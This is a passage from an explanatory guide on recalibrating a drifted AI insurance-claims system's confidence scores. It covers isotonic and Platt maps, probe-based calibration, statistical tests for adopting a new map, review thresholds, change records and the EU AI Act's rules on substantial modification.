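| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Isotonic regression is exact because the system logs only four scores. Temperature scaling leaves the lower three too high by three to five points.

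The insurer has 480 labels, but only 90 are for claims with a score of 0.85. The true accuracy in that band is 0.75, yet an estimate from 90 labels would come out at 0.80 or higher about one time in six. With a threshold of 0.80, that error would let 2,500 claims a week skip review. With 300 labels in the band, the error would occur about 3% of the time. The insurer should therefore collect extra labels in the bands nearest the threshold.

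Two large comparisons found no method that always helps. One of them, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, but not on language models. It ranked the methods by how much each lowered the Brier score on fresh cases, because a step function can lower the ECE and still make the predictions worse. Smooth curves did better than step functions. For two-option systems, the best three methods included Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration, a curve with three adjustable numbers. But Platt scaling applied to the probabilities themselves made the scores of older kinds of model worse.

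The results in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) were less favourable to Platt scaling. Across 21 kinds of classifier, it improved log-loss (a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes) in 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. Strong models often got worse. Both comparisons used test data similar to the models' training data, so there was often little to correct, and recalibration should help more in a system that has drifted.

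### The claims system after the repair

The insurer adopts the isotonic values, and the example assumes that its labels gave exactly the right ones. It also puts the threshold back to 0.80:

| Indicator | At launch, threshold 0.80 | After drift, threshold 0.60 | After repair, threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.094 | 0.1425 | 0.137 |
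| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alerts per week | 1,500 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Review time per week | 250 hours | 83 hours | 667 hours |
| Alert precision | 35% | 50% | 32% |
| Share of errors caught | 44% | 13% | 68% |
| Errors outside the alerts | 675 | 1,625 | 600 |

Recalibration brings the ECE back to zero but barely changes the Brier score, because it can remove only the part of that score due to miscalibration, which was 0.005 here. The system still makes 1,875 wrong decisions a week.

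Much of the practical benefit comes from the 2,500 claims whose score drops from 0.85 to 0.75, which is below the threshold. Alerts now catch 1,275 of the 1,875 weekly errors. If reviewers correct every error caught, 600 a week still go through, fewer than at launch. But the reviews take 667 hours a week, or about 19 full-time jobs, and the insurer is already short of reviewers.

The extra work is justified under the cost rule because reviewing the 2,500 claims costs €25,000 and prevents losses of €31,250. Reviews and remaining errors together cost €70,000 a week, down from €86,250 before the repair but still above the €48,750 at launch, because the repair does not reverse the system's decline.

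If the insurer can still review only 500 claims, it can rank the queue by score. Reviewers will open the same 500 as before, because the recalibration map kept the order, and the log will show the other 3,500 alerts as not reviewed.

### Rolling and online recalibration

An insurer that labels claims every week can regularly refit the map on the most recent ones, but it has to choose how far back to go. If it labels 200 claims a week and uses a five-week window, 40% of the labels would still predate the policy change three weeks after the change took effect, and the map would turn 0.95 into 0.92 instead of 0.90. A two-week window would clear the old labels sooner, but it would contain only about 42 claims at 0.70, which gives a margin of error of 15 points.

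*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) describes a method that updates the slope and shift as each outcome arrives. A further step, calibeating, corrects the scores where even the best Platt curve fits badly. The combined method is guaranteed to be calibrated even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, so the cases don't have to come from one unchanging source, but the method still needs accurate outcomes.

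Regular refitting also keeps the ECE close to zero even when accuracy is falling, so the insurer should watch the error rate and set a limit on how far the map may move before someone investigates.

### A new population with few or no labels

Suppose the insurer takes on a large group of new customers and has no outcomes for them yet. If the new group differs from the old one only in how often the outcome occurs, the insurer can estimate the new frequency and multiply the odds by a constant, as in the sepsis example. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate that frequency without outcomes from the new group, but they assume that customers with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in both groups.

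If the new inputs differ from the old ones, the insurer can give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, warn that these weights can be unstable when the two populations differ greatly. In Dey and colleagues' experiments with large shifts, 500 weighted prompts were equivalent to only 8 to 46 unweighted ones. Dong and colleagues also prove that a change in the inputs can leave calibration intact, so the insurer should test the old scores before replacing them.

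Dey and colleagues propose another route, Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC):

1. The operator trains a probe on old labelled cases. The probe predicts whether an answer is correct from more information than the score alone, such as the model's internal activations.
2. The operator runs the system on unlabelled cases from the new population and records both the ordinary score and the probe's prediction.
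3. Isotonic regression fits a map from the score to the probe's predictions, which take the place of labels.
4. In use, the system applies the map to its ordinary score and no longer needs the probe.

The probe can be wrong about individual cases as long as its errors cancel out at each score. In the earlier example, a new group contract with more physiotherapy claims lowered accuracy in the 0.85 band to 81%. A probe that uses the claim type would average 0.81 in that band without needing any new labels.

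A probe's errors do not cancel if they all go in the same direction. In a simulation, Dey and colleagues compared three probes with the same overall error. The two whose errors cancelled at each score produced nearly perfect maps. The third was always eight points too high, and its map had an avoidable error of 0.0064, sixteen times that of the uncorrected score. More unlabelled cases would not have helped. The insurer's drift is a failure of this kind, because a probe trained under the old policy terms would go on predicting that decisions were right under those terms. The label-free correction in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) is likewise only as reliable as the accuracy estimate it uses.

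The main experiments tested PAIC on two small language models and three kinds of shift. With 500 labelled old prompts and 500 unlabelled new ones, its squared error was 4.9 to 16.4% lower than that of an isotonic map fitted on the old labels. When the Qwen model moved from school mathematics to harder competition problems, the map from old labels raised the error from 0.176 to 0.185, while PAIC lowered it to 0.165. A map fitted on 250 labelled prompts from the new population reached 0.160. In a different test, where only the wording of the problems changed, PAIC did no better than a map fitted on labels.

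An insurer that can afford €2,500 for 250 labels should therefore probably buy them. If it can run the probe on every claim, it should also consider using the probe's prediction as the score. That prediction had a lower error than PAIC in all six main settings. In one further experiment, the probe was a second call to the same model and took 0.04 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the answer and its original score.

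### Deciding whether to adopt a new map

The insurer needs labelled cases that it did not use to fit the map. For each one, it calculates D, the new score's squared error minus the old score's. A negative average D suggests that the new map is better, but with few cases it could be due to chance.

Dey and colleagues limit that risk with a bet like those used for monitoring. They start with an imaginary €1 and multiply it at each case by 1 − s × D/B, where B is the largest possible difference and s is the share of the money at stake. They do this for five fixed values of s and average the results. With a 5% limit, the insurer adopts a map if its average reaches €20 when there is one candidate, or €100 when there are five. A map that doesn't help gives the bet no expected profit, so the chance of adopting one is at most 5%. The guarantee requires independent cases, a map that stays fixed during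 the test, and a number of labels chosen in advance.

About 150 random claims would usually be enough to show that the insurer's old scores are too high on average. The bet would need roughly 1,100 to show that the new scores are better, because they reduce squared error by only 0.005 per claim. Waiting for 1,100 claims before replacing the old scores would be cautious only if those scores did little harm, but they hide errors.

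Dey and colleagues compared their betting rule with a standard statistical test, the one-sided empirical Bernstein bound. They replayed 47,400 adoption decisions on stored answers, using the same candidates, labels and 5% limit for both. The betting rule adopted a candidate that lowered the error on separate test cases in 42.95% of the decisions, compared with 15.09% for the Bernstein test. As far as the test cases could show, neither adopted a candidate that failed to help.

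These percentages measure how readily each test detects an improvement, not how often recalibration works. In 99.29% of its adoptions, the betting rule chose a predictor that used information beyond the score. It chose a PAIC map only 125 times. When the starting score had already been recalibrated, both tests kept it every time. The possible gains there were below 0.001, and each comparison had at most 100 labelled prompts.

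### Better scores do not guarantee better review decisions

One of Dey and colleagues' experiments treated a review as a tenth as bad as an error, so the system accepted answers scored at 0.90 or higher. The new calibration map lowered Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below that threshold. The share of answers accepted without review therefore fell from 73% to zero, although the squared error hardly changed.

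The claims system would have the same problem at a threshold of 0.60. In the example, the new score for the old 0.70 band is exactly 0.60, so those claims pass. If the sample had given 0.59, another 1,000 claims a week would have gone to reviewers. Before switching to a new map, the insurer should run it on last month's log and count the alerts.

It can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. Raising the threshold on the old scale from 0.80 to 0.90 would send reviewers the same 4,000 claims as after the repair. Dey and colleagues compared the two approaches in 24 settings with equal numbers of labels, and choosing thresholds directly on the original score gave a lower average review loss in 23 of them. A new threshold is therefore a good emergency measure, but it does not correct the log, which would still show 0.95 for decisions that are correct 90% of the time. Anyone who relies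 on the score itself still needs the new map.

### Choosing between repair, retraining and suspension

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Scores are wrong, but accuracy and ranking are close to launch | Ranking is close, but there are 675 more errors a week |
| Retrain or correct the system | Accuracy has fallen and engineers know why | The system applies old policy terms |
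| Narrow the use | Errors are concentrated in cases that staff can recognise in advance | Unknown until someone sorts the audited errors by claim type |
| Add reviewers | Reviews prevent more loss than they cost, and reviewers find most planted errors | Worthwhile for 4,000 claims a week, if reviewers take enough time |
| Suspend | Errors cause serious harm and no other remedy works soon enough | Possible for refusals of treatment |

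Recalibration is a temporary fix for the insurer until it can give the system the new policy terms, which may require retraining or only a change to the rules the system applies. Either way, the corrected system needs its own calibration test, because the calibration map fitted to the old system could now make the scores too low.

Until then, the insurer has to limit the harm. Suspending the whole system would mean reviewing 10,000 claims a week by hand, which takes 1,667 hours and about 47 people. The insurer doesn't have that many reviewers, so claimants would wait longer, even for decisions the system would have got right. It could instead let the system approve payments but send every refusal to a person. If the system refuses 10% of claims, that is 1,000 reviews a week. Wrong payments would continue, but nobody would lose treatment because of an unchecked refusal.

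The insurer should not decide whether to keep the system running based only on how many reviewers are available, because the duty to suspend under the AI Act, where it applies, does not depend on staffing. If the audit had found that most of the extra errors were refusals of urgent treatment, and the insurer could not review refusals in time, it would have little justification for keeping the system running.

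### Recording the change

The repair changes the meaning of the score overnight. Average confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.81 and alerts rise from 500 to 4,000, although the system makes the same decisions as the day before. Someone who reads the chart without knowing about the new map could conclude that the system has just broken down. An entry for the change might look like this:

| Field | Content |
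|---|---|
| Calibration map | Version 1; none before |
| In force from | Date and time |
| Values | 0.95 → 0.90; 0.85 → 0.75; 0.70 → 0.60; 0.55 → 0.50 |
| Fitted on | 480 blind labels, with decision dates and policy terms |
| Tested on | Separate labelled claims, with their number and the Brier score before and after |
| Threshold | 0.80, now applied to the calibrated score; previously 0.60 on the raw score |
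| Expected each week | 4,000 alerts, 1,275 errors caught, 600 left |
| Other systems that use the score | Name, owner and date informed |
| Approved by | Name and role |
| Expires | When the corrected system goes live, or after three months |

Old entries should stay unchanged. Claim 48213 had a score of 0.70 when the system refused it, and replacing that with 0.60 would falsify the record of the score the reviewer saw and the threshold was applied to. An analyst who wants one continuous series can apply the new calibration map to the old raw scores in a separate file.

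Accuracy figures need the same separation, because the same logged score can mean different things before and after the repair.

The field for other systems matters because repairing one system can make another perform worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system's risk score sets the alarm limits of another. The provider recalibrates the first system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, and may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

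### When a change is a "substantial modification"

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Schnurr explains that a third party that makes such a change becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. An insurer that bought its claims system could take on those duties by reconfiguring it.

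The drift is probably not a modification, since nobody changed the system. Recalibration is a change, but Schnurr thinks it probably falls outside the definition if a change plan declared in advance covers it. The Act also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, but according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the provider must have determined those changes in advance and had them assessed. Online recalibration within fixed limits would fit that description fairly well. A calibration map that staff refit once a year fits it less well, so the provider should make sure its original assessment covered such refits.

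Lowering a threshold could be harder to defend than using a new calibration map. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants through the vendor's own settings. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. He leaves open whether it is a substantial modification, and suggests that official guidance should cover changes to safety thresholds and human oversight. When the claims manager cut the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, 400 more errors a week went through without an alert. If the original assessment assumed a threshold of about 0.80, an authority could reasonably ask whether the system still met the Act's requirements for human oversight.

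A new model from an outside supplier raises the same question, and the insurer cannot leave it to the supplier to answer. Punzi and colleagues note that a company that builds a high-risk system around someone else's model is responsible for the system's compliance, even if it lacks the technical information to show that the system complies.

Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition. His reading is still a useful guide because the Commission's guidelines were not ready when he published it in June 2026. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by including the likely repairs in its first assessment. For the claims system, that assessment could allow isotonic or Platt maps fitted on at least 500 blind labels, require a test on separate cases, and permit thresholds between 0.75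 and 0.90. The repair above would need 20 more labels to qualify, and the cut to 0.60 would have required a new review of the risks first.
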